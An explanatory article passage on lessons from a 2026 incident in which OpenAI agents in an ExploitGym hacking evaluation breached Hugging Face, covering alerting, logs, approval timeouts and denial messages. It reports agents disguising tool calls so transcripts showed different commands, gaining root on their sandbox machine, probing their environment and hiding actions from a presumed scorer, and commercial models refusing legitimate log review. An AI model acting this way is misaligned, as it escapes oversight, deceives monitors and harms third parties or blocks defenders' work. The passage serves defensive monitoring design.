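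The greater delay came earlier, after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, reached people who could have stopped the run. They correctly identified the source. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More detailed telemetry would not have helped if the people on call still considered the behaviour acceptable for a hacking test.

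According to *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting, because monitoring systems often classify blocked attempts as informational. Kaspersky recommends raising their priority automatically when their number jumps.

OpenAI's account of the detection mentions its monitoring tool, service logs and the models' written reasoning (chain of thought). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviews the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's list of main sources mentions system-call traces or other kernel event records.

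Kernel records could have made the reconstruction easier. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the disguised calls the reviewers found were small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read, so the two accounts may be about different logs.

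A kernel record of each program start would have shown which program started and when. But on 9 July an agent gained root on the virtual machine containing its sandbox, so a record stored only on that machine might not have been trustworthy. METR's review didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm the detection times.

OpenAI is adding host-level sensors to detect privilege escalation and other suspicious behaviour. It also claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and an early alert helps only if the team then stops the run.

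Hugging Face detected the attack with a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because the log contained real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. A team that plans to use a model for reviews should test it on attack data before an incident. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

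### When nobody answers

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

Published designs differ on what should happen when an approval request times out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose between ending the action and continuing to hold it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also permits another reminder or a "safe default". *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* is stricter. It denies deferred actions by default and recommends denying actions whose approval requests time out. AARM's rule is safer for irreversible actions, since otherwise an agent's request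 could go through just because it arrived at night.

Stopping has a cost, which matters most when alarms are often false. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm if the agent continues and D the cost of delaying legitimate work. If stopping prevents the whole harm, it is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)D

In the earlier hypothetical company, 8 of about 508 alerts were real, so H would have to be more than about 60 times D. The harm from a leaked customer database could easily exceed that threshold if the alternative is waiting until morning. The harm from a wrongly formatted file on a test machine probably wouldn't, so the agent could continue with a note in the log.

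Holding a system call for hours is rarely practical, because the program or the harness may reach its own time limit first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead describes a system that registers a pending request, notifies the approver and resumes the agent's work after the answer. If the agent tries to open a connection, the kernel can refuse the first attempt at once. The agent can then do other work and try again if the developer approves the address. ContractWarden avoids the wait by requiring the decision before the agent starts, but then nobody can approve access that the agent turns out to need later.

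The decision service can also fail. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a design that halts the agent when it can't reach a separate authorisation service. The paper calls this service a "kernel", but it isn't part of Linux. Halting prevents unchecked actions, but an outage stops every agent that depends on the service. A company could reduce the damage by keeping fixed rules in force in the Linux kernel and halting only the work that needs a new decision from the service.

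### What to tell the agent

In ActPlane's tests, agents complied much more often when a denial included an explanation. But a hostile agent can also learn from the explanation how the monitor works.

The July incident suggests that agents can use such information. The ExploitGym agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, so they put considerable effort into disguising their actions. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents were therefore responding to a guess, and a denial that described a real check would have given them more information.

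Telling an agent about a fixed limit, such as "tests may connect only to this machine", reveals little, because the agent could discover the limit by trying one connection. But an explanation that mentions a size threshold or a suspicious combination of events shows the agent which activity the monitor misses. The agent should therefore receive only the fixed limit and a permitted alternative, and the full reason for an alert should go only to the reviewer.

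The alternatives that a denial message offers should include giving up on the task. OpenAI's models never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI considers such tasks a significant reason the agents began probing their environment. If the message only repeats the prohibition, the agent still has an impossible task. In the Python project, the message could read: "Tests may connect only to this machine. If the task needs an outside service, stop and report that."
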